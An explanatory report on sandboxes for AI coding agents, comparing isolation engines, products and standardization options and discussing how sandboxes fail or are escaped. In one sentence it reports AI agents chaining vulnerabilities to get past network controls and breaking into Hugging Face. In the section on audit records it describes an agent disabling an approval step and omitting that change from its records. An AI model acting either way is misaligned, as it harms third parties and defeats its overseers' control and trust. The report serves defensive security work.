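# Fragmentation and standardization in sandboxes for AI agents

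## What does a sandbox for an AI agent do, and which parts could be standardized?

A sandbox for an AI agent is an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and machine resources the agent can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. One of those tools is usually a command line, which lets the agent do nearly everything its user could do on the same machine. Developers have responded with many competing sandboxes. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22, including Prasakis's own, and most of them first appeared in public within about a year. Software containers settled on common specifications after 2015. Whether agent sandboxes are heading the same way, and whether they should, depends on which parts would be standardized.

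A sandbox enforces limits on an agent through software that the model does not control. An operator could instead write the limits into the agent's instructions, but Pirch and colleagues explain that this is weak protection. Only the model applies those instructions, so text that it reads later can override them.

### A coding agent at work

In an ordinary job, a coding agent clones a repository, installs the packages the project depends on, runs the tests and returns a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change.

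Without a sandbox, each of those steps runs with the permissions of whoever started the agent. An ordinary process on Linux or Windows can reach any file, network or stored setting that its user can reach, according to the *Security* page of WASI, a system interface for WebAssembly. Installing packages is risky because a package can run its own setup script, and the agent may have picked the package by a name that the model made up. Running the tests executes whatever code the repository's contributors put in them. Luis Cardoso's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (2026) lists what such code can take from a developer's machine without breaking anything: login keys, cloud credentials, private source code, a route into the internal network, and paid computing time. Running agents without a sandbox may well be the norm. Fewer than 40% of the coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey used one,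 but he surveyed only 68 people, recruited them largely through his own contacts, and treats the figure as anecdotal.

| Protection | What it removes | What the job still needs |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | Login keys, other projects, personal documents | The cloned repository and some scratch space |
| Network limits | Internal servers, arbitrary upload addresses | The code host and the package registry |
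| Credential handling | The secret itself, which stays outside the sandbox | A way to make approved requests that require the secret |
| Resource limits | Runaway builds, hidden currency mining | Enough memory and processor time for the tests |
| Disposal after the run | Anything that a setup script left behind | The patch |

The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* guide describes similar limits. The agent can access the project's working files and a filtered network connection, but not the host's other files, its running programs, or any secret that nobody passed in. The login token for the model stays on the host. The Docker product covered in the guide routes web traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the same proxy serves as the boundary for credentials.

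File limits protect the host from the agent, while network limits protect the data inside the sandbox and third parties outside it. Prasakis cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents chained several vulnerabilities to get past their network controls and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Some risks remain even when a sandbox covers all five rows of the table. If the agent can read a private repository and send data to any address, it can leak the repository without escaping the sandbox. Cardoso calls this policy leakage and attributes many failures of agent sandboxes to it. The patch is also meant to leave the sandbox. Once a developer merges it, the new code runs elsewhere with other permissions, so somebody still has to review it.

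### Five kinds of isolation

A program makes a system call when it needs to open a file, contact a server or start another program. The call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full privileges. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which code handles that request. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* suggests comparing them by how much of the kernel's internal state a workload shares with its neighbours. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* page uses "escape" to mean that code from inside the sandbox runs on the host machine. The isolation engine is the software that is supposed to prevent escapes.

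With operating-system policy, the agent runs on the host's own kernel under added rules. On Linux, Landlock lets a process restrict itself. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules for directories, network ports and, in the newest version, some privileged operations. Every program the agent starts afterwards inherits the rules and cannot remove them, so they also apply to a package's setup script. Apple's macOS has a comparable mechanism, Seatbelt, and the Linux tool bubblewrap uses other kernel features to give a program a restricted view of the system. Because the host kernel enforces the restrictions, a bug in any part of it that the rules leave reachable can let the agent escape them. If the rules are too loose, the agent can do harm without exploiting a bug. Loose rules are hard to avoid. The developers of gVisor, a rival approach, consider it extremely difficult to write a reliable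 policy for previously unseen programs, which an agent runs when it installs packages. Landlock's network rules also work by port, so a rule that lets the agent fetch packages over the usual web port lets it contact every other web server on that port.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of a machine, sharing the machine's operating-system kernel. Linux builds it from namespaces, which hide other processes, files and network interfaces; control groups, which cap memory and processor time; and a filter called seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. Because the host kernel still enforces the boundary, Prasakis puts containers in the same class as Landlock and Seatbelt. A container fails if the kernel or the program that sets the container up has a reachable bug, or if an operator configures it carelessly, for instance by granting it administrative powers over the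 host. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, cite a count of 224 distinct system calls for a typical Ubuntu Linux installation, against 15 for a trivial program. A stricter filter therefore helps, but one strict enough to be reassuring would break some of the packages that the coding agent installs. Agache and colleagues also note that people use "container" both for a way of packaging software and for this way of isolating it. A different isolation engine can run the same package.

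A userspace kernel is a program that runs between the workload and the host kernel and handles most of the workload's system calls itself. gVisor, the best-known example, reimplements the Linux interface in Go and never passes a call straight through. When the agent's tests read a file or start a process, gVisor handles the request. The system calls that gVisor itself makes to the host kernel come from a short list, with 68 calls when networking is enabled and 53 when it is not, in one configuration that Cardoso cites. An attacker therefore needs one flaw in gVisor and another in the host kernel, and gVisor's developers stress that the two share no code. The drawback is that the workload cannot use any kernel feature that gVisor lacks, and *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a competing tool, singles out build tools as programs that suffer from this.

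MicroVMs are small, fast-starting virtual machines, each with its own kernel. The agent can be administrator inside one, install what it likes and even take over the guest kernel without escaping. An escape requires a failure in the processor, in the host kernel's virtualization code or in the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the guest's simulated disk and network card. Agache and colleagues wrote Firecracker, the monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, in about 50,000 lines of code, while the general-purpose monitor QEMU has more than 1.4 million. KVM, the part of Linux that both use, adds another 120,000. A Firecracker machine reaches application code in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead, which answers much of the old complaint that virtual machines are slow and heavy. gVisor's *Security Model*, which describes a competing design, warns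 against treating virtualization hardware as proof of safety, because the code that simulates devices can be more complicated than a simple system call.

Language runtimes remove the system calls. A WebAssembly module starts with no access to files or networks and can use only the functions that the surrounding program supplies. The runtime enforces this boundary, which fails if the runtime or its compiler has a bug, or if the surrounding program supplies too powerful a function. Wasmtime's developers are adding hardware-assisted checks to their runtime to limit the damage from compiler bugs. This kind of isolation suits a small tool, such as one that formats a source file, but is poorly suited to the coding agent's whole job, because cloning, installing and testing require ordinary Linux programs. Amazon's engineers ruled out language-level isolation for Lambda for the same reason.

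These five can be ranked roughly by how directly they expose the host kernel, but each step away from the kernel adds other code that the operator has to trust. None of the five solves the problem of side channels, where a program infers secrets from timing or from shared hardware. gVisor's developers leave that defence to the host and the processor, and WebAssembly's *Security* page lists timing attacks among those that remain possible.

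### Six things that could become common

If two companies each say they run the coding agent in a "standard sandbox", it is not obvious what their sandboxes have in common. Writers divide a sandbox into different parts. Cardoso divides it into boundary, policy and lifecycle. *Agent Sandbox Architectures* has four separate kinds of isolation with lifecycle on top, and Kingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, has seven layers, from compute isolation to monitoring. These lists sort protections, but for standardization it is more useful to sort by what suppliers would have to agree on, which gives six layers.

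The environment image is the set of files from which the sandbox starts, such as the compiler, the language version and the system libraries. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), a Linux Foundation project, already maintains common container specifications, which include an image format. Development containers use a configuration file that Agentic Software Engineering presents as a standardized way to define a reproducible environment. With a common image format, the agent's tests run with the same tools at every supplier.

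The next part is the interface that creates and deletes sandboxes. An operator uses it to request a sandbox with a certain image, amount of memory and set of restrictions, and later to destroy it. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* takes a good rule from the OCI's version of this interface: the engine must apply every configured restriction before the user's program starts, and if it cannot apply one, creation must fail. Otherwise the operator could get a weaker sandbox than they requested without knowing it.

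Once a sandbox exists, an agent uses a separate interface to send it commands, such as "run the tests", and to receive the output, the exit code and the patch. Willison describes three sandbox servers that share one such interface, so any of several coding agents can send commands to any of them.

A sandbox policy sets which files, network addresses and credentials the agent may use, and a common policy language would let an operator write those rules once. Agreeing on such a language looks harder than agreeing on commands, because isolation engines differ in what they can enforce. Landlock's network rules cover ports, Willison's servers can filter by host name, and *Sandlock* can filter by the method and path of a single web request. An operator could therefore use *Sandlock* to let the agent download from the package registry but never publish there, which is impossible to express as a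 port rule.

A sandbox can also record which commands ran, which connections it blocked, and which policy was in force at the time. A common format for these records would let an auditor compare two products, provided that the agent could not edit the records. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) raises this problem for descriptions that a system generates about itself. An agent that can switch off an approval step can also leave that change out of the description. The paper proposes recording changes at the point where they take effect and reconciling them with configuration that someone observes independently. Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. For example, Landlock lets a policy's author suppress the log entries for chosen denials, though Salaün advises against suppressing them wholesale because that would hide surprising denials.

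The last part is the security baseline, a minimum set of protections that a sandbox must provide, stated so that somebody can check it. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* proposes seven checkable properties, one of which, a hardware boundary, would by itself disqualify containers and userspace kernels. Bubblewrap's maintainers, by contrast, decline to promise any level of security. Their tool comes with no policy, and its protection depends entirely on the arguments that another program passes to it. An auditor who knows only that an agent runs in bubblewrap therefore knows which engine it uses, but almost nothing about its level of security.

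Standardizing one layer of a sandbox does not standardize the others. gVisor works with Docker as a drop-in engine, so an operator can use the same image and creation interface to start the coding agent under gVisor or Docker's usual engine. The isolation still differs, because one kernel bug can be enough to escape the usual engine, whereas an attacker generally needs two separate flaws to escape gVisor.

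Even two operators with identical Landlock policy files could have quite different sandboxes, because the protection depends on which version of Landlock's interface the kernel supports. Rules for TCP connections work from version 4, rules for UDP (the other common way of sending network data) from version 10, and rules for privileged operations from version 12. Salaün recommends that a program detect the version and drop whatever the running kernel does not support. If the kernel has no Landlock, his sample code prints a message and returns normally. This is sensible for a desktop application that should keep working on old machines, but it could leave an operator wrongly believing that a coding agent cannot open network connections. The OCI rule does the opposite and requires creation to fail.

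### What "standard" can mean

"Standard", like "sandbox", is used loosely. A specification is a written description of behaviour that different programs can implement. A reference implementation is a working program, maintained alongside a specification, that shows what the specification means. It helps where the text is vague, for example about whether the agent gets the partial output of a test run that hit its time limit. A conformance test is a shared test that checks whether a program follows the specification. Certification adds an organization that vouches for the result and can withdraw its approval. A de facto standard needs none of these, and arises when so many people use one product or format that everyone else finds it easier to copy it.

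Any layer can have one of these without the rest. For example, gVisor's developers describe their engine as "OCI-compliant", which refers to a specification but doesn't show who tested the engine or how. A test covers only what its specification covers. A product with no isolation could pass a conformance test for the interface that runs commands if the test only started a sandbox, ran a test suite that was bound to fail, and checked that the right exit code came back.

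An operator who wants to move the coding agent from one supplier to another mostly needs common images and interfaces. An auditor needs a common record and a baseline, and may not care which interface delivered the commands. Neither clearly needs every supplier to use the same isolation engine, and if every supplier did, a flaw in it would expose all their customers at once.

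## Which agent sandboxes exist, and what do they share underneath?

Agent sandboxes use more than one isolation engine, but far fewer than the number of products suggests. Of the 22 sandboxes on Prasakis's list, twelve give the agent a separate kernel, nearly always in a microVM: Arrakis, CodeRunner, CUA, Deno, Docker Sandboxes, E2B, microsandbox, Shuru, SideKernel, SmolVM, Sprites and VibeBox. Seven share the host's kernel. Agent Safehouse, Fence, Landrun and nono do so by applying operating-system policy, while AIO, OpenSandbox and Yolobox run containers. Capsule uses WebAssembly, and Daytona and pctx each combine two kinds of isolation.

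Prasakis writes that shared-kernel and language-runtime sandboxes dominate the market, and he is probably right, even though microVMs dominate these counts. He was looking for competitors to his own microVM product, and his table leaves out the shared-kernel sandboxes built into coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A count of products also ignores how many people use each one. VibeBox and Docker Sandboxes each get a row, although VibeBox's only developer published changes for eleven days in February 2026 and Prasakis could not get it to work on either of two Macs.

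### Sandboxes built into coding agents

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, July 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent programs along seven dimensions, one of which is safety and permissions. It mostly covers versions released that month. The researchers did not attack the sandboxes or measure how well they work. For Claude Code, they had only a snapshot of the source that had been circulating since March, so the current product may differ. OpenClaw is also an unusual inclusion, since it is a messaging assistant that hands coding jobs to other agents.

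| Agent | Isolation mechanism |
|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Bubblewrap on Linux, with Landlock as a fallback; Seatbelt on macOS; restricted processes on Windows |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Docker, bubblewrap, gVisor or LXC containers on Linux; Seatbelt on macOS; restricted processes on Windows |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Bubblewrap on Linux; Seatbelt on macOS; off until the user turns it on |
| OpenHands | Docker or Apptainer containers, or a remote workspace |
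| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity or bubblewrap, as the user chooses |
| Hermes | None for commands on the user's own system; Docker, Singularity, a remote login, Modal or Daytona as alternatives |
| Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None built in |

Five of the eleven therefore ship without a sandbox, and Hermes has none unless the user sets its commands to run elsewhere. Program size does not explain the difference, since Hermes and OpenCode are among the largest in the study, at roughly 642,000 and 578,000 lines of code.

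Some of these developers left the sandbox out on purpose. Pi's developers leave isolation to optional extensions because, according to the documentation, users could easily mistake a partial sandbox inside the program for a real security boundary. OpenCode's developers focused on permissions instead. The program parses each shell command and asks the user before certain actions, such as reaching outside the project, but it allows most things inside the project by default. In OpenCode's code, "sandbox" means a git worktree, a second working copy of the repository. A worktree keeps the agent's edits separate from the developer's, but it doesn't stop a package's setup script from reading login keys.

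Security mechanisms in coding agents are often off by default. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten mechanisms in each of 40 agents. Two researchers and three language models separately rated every combination of agent and mechanism, using documentation and any available source code. They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 combinations, and in 109 of those the user has to turn it on. These totals include automatic approval, which removes a safeguard and is off by default in 26 of the 30 agents that have it. Excluding automatic approval, 83 mechanisms are off by default and 92 are on. Another 112 combinations remained unresolved, most of them in closed-source products.

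Developers turn on Claude Code's sandbox with the `/sandbox` command. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that shell commands and any programs they start can then write only inside the project directory, though they can still read most of the computer. Their network traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. If the agent installs a malicious package, the setup script cannot alter system files but may well be able to read private files, so keeping those files private depends mostly on the network rule.

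According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, this sandbox confines only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools run outside it under separate permission rules. Servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools, run unconfined on the host. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing from a Linux machine, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless an administrator has changed a setting to make this an error. The OCI rule for containers is stricter and requires creation to fail in a comparable case.

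Anthropic also publishes the isolation code as an open-source package called sandbox-runtime, still in beta, which can wrap any program. Starting Claude Code through it puts the file tools and MCP servers inside the boundary too. By default, the runtime blocks network access and nearly all file writes, so the coding agent cannot work until someone writes a policy. The same settings file can also give different protection on different operating systems. The runtime automatically protects certain sensitive project files, such as those that can make git run a program. On macOS it checks for these files at every write, but on Linux it lists them only once, at launch, so it misses those in a repository that the agent clones later.

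According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI has invested more in sandboxing than any other developer in their study. On Linux, Codex's sandbox makes the file system read-only except for chosen directories, hides other processes and gives commands their own network namespace. It keeps the repository's git data and Codex's own settings read-only even when they are inside a writable project. Reading is still broadly allowed, as in Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues show that in the mode that lets Codex edit a project, a single setting turns network access on or off. In addition to the sandbox, Codex has rules that allow or forbid particular commands, and a second model reviews requests that would otherwise go to the user.

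Gemini CLI has a similar sandbox for the same three operating systems. Its policy depends on the approval mode. In planning mode, for example, the agent can read files but not change them. Before running each command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) whose names or values look like credentials. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumers in June 2026, though enterprise customers can still use it. Google moved consumers to Antigravity CLI, which is closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect its sandbox in the same way.

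### Tools that run on the developer's machine

A developer whose agent has no sandbox, or has one the developer does not trust, can install a separate tool. The lightest kind leaves the agent on the host's kernel. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, nono, which applies Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The tool adds lists of permitted network destinations, a proxy that holds credentials, and signatures that show whether anyone has altered the agent's instruction files.

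Docker Sandboxes takes the heavier approach. When the developer starts it in a project directory, it creates a microVM with its own kernel and copy of Docker's container software, so the coding agent can build and run containers there for its tests. Docker's documentation describes two ways to share the repository. In the default mode, the agent edits the developer's own files, and the changes appear on the host immediately. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and can only read the original. Installed packages survive a restart, as would anything unwanted that a setup script left behind.

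The proxy that carries web traffic for Docker Sandboxes allows only destinations on a list. The default list is broad, and one entry covers every Google service under a single domain. An older page of Docker's documentation describes the previous default, which let a new sandbox contact anything except private and other blocked addresses. Here too, local MCP servers run on the host with the host's permissions.

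microsandbox, an open-source tool, also gives each sandbox a microVM with its own kernel. It starts from ordinary OCI images, so a developer can reuse an existing environment for the tests. Its current network rule resembles the one in Docker's older page. By default, sandboxes can reach the public internet but not private addresses, including those that cloud machines use to look up their own credentials. The user can limit access to a list of destinations or turn the network off. The sandbox holds placeholders instead of real credentials, and software on the host substitutes the real values only in requests to approved destinations.

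These defaults matter if a setup script tries to upload the cloned repository to an unknown server. Microsandbox would allow the upload. Docker Sandboxes would block it unless the server was on the list, and Claude Code's sandbox would prompt the developer for approval. Anthropic's runtime would also block it, but it would already have blocked the package download. The two microVM products isolate the host more strongly, but in this case microsandbox gives less protection by default than a sandbox that shares the host's kernel.

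### Hosted services

Hosted services run the agent's commands on the supplier's machines. An escape would threaten the supplier and perhaps its other customers, rather than the developer's laptop, so suppliers have good reason to use a separate kernel. Prasakis reports that E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker microVMs. E2B's source code is public, but he classes it as a product customers cannot deploy locally. Sprites and Deno's service are closed source and also use microVMs. Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June 2026. His table lists it with both shared-kernel isolation and microVMs, so customers cannot tell from the supplier's name alone which kind of isolation they are getting.

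Some agents can use these services interchangeably with local tools. Hermes, for example, can send the same command to a Docker container on the developer's machine or to a hosted service such as Daytona or Modal. Other services in Kingscote's November 2026 survey of the field include Northflank, Blaxel, Microsoft's Azure Container Apps sandboxes and Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers, which isolate code within a JavaScript runtime. Like WebAssembly, that kind of runtime would be poorly suited to the coding agent's job.

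Local and hosted products are becoming less distinct. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a service Docker launched in September that lets users control hosted microVMs with the same command-line tool as local ones. Local use is free, even for commercial work, but Docker charges for cloud computing time and central policy management. microsandbox also has a hosted version with the same programming interface as the local one, but only the local version lets users lift the block on private addresses.

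Running Claude Code "in its sandbox" can mean two different things. A local copy has an optional sandbox around its shell commands, built on bubblewrap or Seatbelt. In a cloud session, Anthropic runs all of Claude Code in an isolated virtual machine, behind a proxy that allows a default list of destinations. Another proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine and issues narrower credentials for use inside.

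### Releases from Amazon and Nvidia

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Strands Box in October 2026 as a developer preview that so far runs only on Macs with Apple processors. It confines the agent with Seatbelt and leaves it four ways out: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for MCP servers and a network gateway (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*). A policy engine called Dogwood checks each action through these routes before it runs and blocks anything that no rule permits.

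This design is distinctive because the four share one history of events, so a rule can depend on what the agent has already done. An operator could let the coding agent push its patch only after the tests have passed. Another rule could block web requests once the agent has read a directory of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. A fixed list of permitted hosts cannot express either rule. However, if the operator grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system handles reads and writes to it, and Dogwood does not detect them.

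Marc Brooker, who wrote Amazon's companion post about the design, concedes that Strands Box requires its users to trust more code than simpler sandboxes do, including complicated code such as the interpreters. A bug in that code could let an agent get around the policy. Amazon chose Seatbelt even though it has a microVM, Firecracker, whose paper Brooker co-wrote. Firecracker depends on a part of the Linux kernel that Macs don't have.

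Nvidia's OpenShell makes policy decisions in a separate program. *Airlock* (2026) describes OpenShell's four components. The user talks only to a gateway, which accepts policies and credentials and starts a supervisor for each agent. A small process called the broker runs the agent inside the sandbox. A compute driver places the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network path from the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

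When the coding agent tries to download a package, the broker uses seccomp to intercept the attempt and passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the policy, adds any credential the request needs, opens the real connection and relays the data. Landlock limits which files the agent can touch. If the agent took over the broker, the outer barrier should still keep it off the network, because the broker has no network connection of its own.

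The table compares the products whose default rules are known. Two of them can run in either place, and Claude Code has a separate entry for each of its sandboxes.

| Product | Isolation engine | Where it runs | Licence | Default network rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Local | Proprietary | Asks about each new domain, once the sandbox is on |
| sandbox-runtime | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Local | Open source | Denies everything |
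| Codex | Seatbelt, bubblewrap or Windows restrictions | Local | Open source | Separate network namespace on Linux; a setting opens it |
| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt, Windows restrictions or one of four Linux options | Local | Apache 2.0 | Depends on the approval mode |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | Local or hosted | Apache 2.0 | Allows the public internet, blocks private addresses |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | Local or hosted | Closed source, free for local use | Denies all but a broad list |
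| Claude Code, cloud session | Virtual machine | Hosted | Subscription service | Denies all but a default list |
| Strands Box | Seatbelt | Local | Open source | Denies all that no rule permits |
| OpenShell | Landlock and seccomp within a container or similar | Operator's machines | Open source | Allows only what the supervisor's policy permits |

### The same few engines underneath

Sorting the products by engine instead of by supplier makes the field look much smaller.

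| Engine | Products that use it, at least as an option |
|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Claude Code, sandbox-runtime, Codex, Gemini CLI, Strands Box, nono, Fence, Agent Safehouse |
| Bubblewrap | Claude Code, sandbox-runtime, Codex, Gemini CLI, Mini-SWE-Agent, Fence |
| Landlock | nono, Landrun, OpenShell, Codex |
| Ordinary containers, usually under runc | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Gemini CLI, Hermes, Yolobox, AIO, OpenSandbox |
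| Firecracker | E2B, Vercel Sandbox |
| gVisor | Gemini CLI |

Concentration is greatest on the Mac, where eight products from at least seven developers depend on Seatbelt, which only Apple maintains. Codex and Gemini CLI start it through the same Apple program. On Linux, bubblewrap has a similar position among the coding agents from the large AI companies. Those agents probably have many users. In Prasakis's survey, which is only anecdotal evidence, 59 of the 68 people who used coding agents used Claude Code, 26 used Codex and 10 used Gemini CLI.

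The case is weaker for microVMs. The twelve separate-kernel products in Prasakis's table, its largest class, do not all share an engine, because "microVM" describes a kind of machine and not the program that runs it. E2B uses Firecracker. SideKernel has its own virtual machine monitor, which Prasakis wrote in Swift on top of Apple's virtualization framework, and uses the Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project. A flaw in Firecracker's simulated devices would not automatically affect SideKernel, or vice versa, so the class should not be treated as one shared point of failure.

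Nearly all of these products use the Linux kernel, but in different ways. Landlock, bubblewrap and ordinary containers rely entirely on the host's kernel for isolation, while Firecracker relies mainly on that kernel's virtualization code. The same kernel flaw could therefore be critical for one product and minor for another.

A sandbox's strength also depends on the host's operating system. Prasakis classes Yolobox, AIO and OpenSandbox as shared-kernel sandboxes, which on a Linux computer means they share the developer's own kernel. He notes that on a Mac they can run only inside a Linux virtual machine, which Docker Desktop or a similar program supplies. An agent that broke out of the container would land in that virtual machine first, so the same product has a stronger boundary on a Mac, though not by design.

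Products that share an engine can still behave very differently. Claude Code's sandbox and Anthropic's runtime use the same two engines, but Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and prompts the user about new domains, while the runtime covers a whole program and denies all network access. Strands Box, which also uses Seatbelt, evaluates each action against the agent's history. For a user, these products differ almost entirely in their policy, their interface and what they put inside the boundary.

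Developers have also converged on a design without sharing its code. Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox, nono, OpenShell, Strands Box and SideKernel all keep credentials outside the sandbox and add them to approved outgoing requests. Each developer has written a separate proxy to do this, with its own way of specifying which requests to approve. A bug in one of these proxies should affect only that product, unlike a bug in Seatbelt. But someone has to examine each proxy separately, and this is some of the most sensitive code in these products because it handles the credentials.

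Agents that share an engine can run different copies of it. Claude Code uses the bubblewrap that the user installs from a Linux distribution. Since mid-2026, OpenAI has compiled its own copy into Codex and made Landlock a fallback. If bubblewrap's maintainers fixed a flaw, Claude Code's users would normally get the fix through their system updates, while Codex's users would have to install a new version of Codex after OpenAI updated its copy.

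## What does the variety cost users, and what does it give them?

The variety hurts customers most visibly when they want to switch suppliers. They write their software for one supplier's interface, and even suppliers that use the same engine usually have different interfaces. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) explains that many suppliers have their own ways to create, store, connect, secure and delete sandboxes, so an agent built for one supplier becomes tightly coupled to it. The foundation has an interest in making this argument because it hosts a project that offers a common interface, but the coupling is real. A company that moves its coding agent to another supplier can often keep its OCI image, but it has to rewrite the code that creates the sandbox, starts the tests and fetches the patch.

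### Daytona's self-hosting customers

Open-source code seemed to give Daytona's users some protection against depending on one company. Daytona first released its code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and described the right to fork it (to develop a copy separately) as the community's safeguard if the project went off course. The company later switched to the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to share the changes. When it published version 0.179.0 on 21 May 2026, Daytona still described its platform as open source. Three weeks later, it announced that it was closing its production code (Daytona, 2026).

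Daytona gave security as its only reason for no longer publishing its code. It argued that AI can now search public code for exploitable flaws faster than any human team, and that a business whose whole product is isolation should not publish the design of its boundary. This is a reasonable worry, but the old code remains public, so attackers can still study any of it that Daytona has not rewritten. E2B's *Built in the open* takes the opposite view, that customers' security teams should be able to read the exact code that enforces the boundary.

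The closure most affected people who ran Daytona on their own machines. The setup described in Daytona's guide for them, *Open Source Deployment*, runs twelve services. Eight are general-purpose programs, such as a PostgreSQL database, that other projects maintain. The other four, including the main server and the service that hosts the sandboxes, appear to be Daytona's own, and the company no longer updates the public versions. The notices in Daytona's *Updates* from before the closure include an advisory about sandboxes exposing API credentials and a security update for a flaw known as Copy Fail. Self-hosting users now have to notice and fix such problems themselves.

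Helix's *Self-Hosted E2B Alternatives* (2026) states that nobody is patching Daytona's public code. Helix sells a competing product, so it has an interest in alarming Daytona's users, but no maintained community successor seems to have appeared. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists 5,572 forks of the repository, but this is little evidence of maintenance because GitHub counts every copy as a fork, including those nobody has changed.

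Daytona's *Bring Your Own Compute (BYOC)* explains how customers can run sandboxes on their own machines while Daytona operates the control plane, the software that manages the sandboxes. Helix therefore overstates the limitation by calling Daytona a hosted-only product. The arrangement helps customers that must keep their data in a particular place, but they still depend on Daytona, and it would not suit a network with no outside connection.

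A common interface would have made it easier for users to leave Daytona, though it would not have patched the abandoned code. E2B still lets customers install its whole system in their own cloud accounts, but a Daytona user who switched to it would have to rewrite software as well as learn to operate the new system. Customers of the hosted service had less to do in June, because the announcement changed where they get Daytona's programming libraries but not how the service works. They had already had to adapt to breaking changes in those libraries, however, and a company with a private interface can make such changes at any time.

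### One rule in three tools

Sandbox policies are also hard to move from one sandbox to another. Suppose an agent may read and write one folder, may reach only the package registry, and must never see the API key. The table shows how to express this policy in Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel and one of the three prototypes described in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026). The entries for Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel draw on tests by Prasakis.

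| Part of the rule | external-sandbox-v86 (Willison) | Docker Sandboxes | SideKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write this folder | Start it with `--mount-rw "project=$PWD"` | Start it in the folder | Start it in the folder |
| Reach only the package registry | Add `--proxy` and allow the registry's host | Narrow the list of allowed destinations | Not possible |
| Never see the API key | Have the proxy add the key to requests for that host | Put the key in the built-in secret store | Possible only for Claude's own login |

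SideKernel's network control is too coarse. Its switch either opens the whole internet, so a malicious package can upload the folder anywhere, or blocks everything except the service that runs Claude, so the agent cannot install packages. Prasakis plans to add a list of permitted destinations and a store for other secrets in later versions.

Docker Sandboxes can express nearly all of the rule, but an operator can't allow access to only the registry and still have a working agent. The agent runs inside the sandbox, so it also has to reach the service that runs its model.

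In Willison's design, the agent runs on the user's Mac and sends its commands to the sandbox, so the network rule can be applied literally. But the sandbox confines only what the agent sends there, so Willison starts the coding agent Pi with `--no-builtin-tools`, which stops it from using its ordinary tools on the Mac. Part of the policy is therefore in the agent's settings, and an operator who copied only the sandbox's settings to another machine would lose that part.

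Even where all three parts work, the agent can still use a key it cannot see. Docker Sandboxes and Willison's prototype both have rules about destinations. If the proxy adds a key to every request for the registry, and that key permits publishing, the agent can publish a package. *Sandlock*'s rules can distinguish downloading from publishing and would prevent this, but neither of the other two tools has an obvious place to put such rules.

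Each translation gives the operator another chance to make a mistake, and people already make many when they write rules for agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a study that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had posted on GitHub. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. These lists are a weaker kind of rule than those in the table, so the rates don't carry over directly to sandboxes. Rashidi found no study of how often people make mistakes when writing sandbox policies or moving them between tools.

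### Does fragmentation keep people from using sandboxes?

Many people use no sandbox, perhaps because fragmentation makes choosing and configuring one awkward. The only survey evidence here comes from Prasakis, who questioned 80 people before building SideKernel. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) ran them in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried.

Prasakis, who treats the results as anecdotal, recruited respondents informally through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects use among developers in general to be lower. The figure may also be too low, because seven of the 35 people who had "never used" a sandbox said the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. Counting them as users would raise the share to 33 of 68, or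 49%, although some of the seven may not have realized that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

The 33 current and former users most often complained about everyday inconvenience. Eight had trouble with network connections between the sandbox and their own machine, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Five found installation too hard, and another five found it confusing to manage several sandboxes at once. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Six of the seven who had given up said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

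People who had never used a sandbox gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

| Reason | Respondents, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 |
| Benefit does not seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The coding agent's built-in sandbox is sufficient | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

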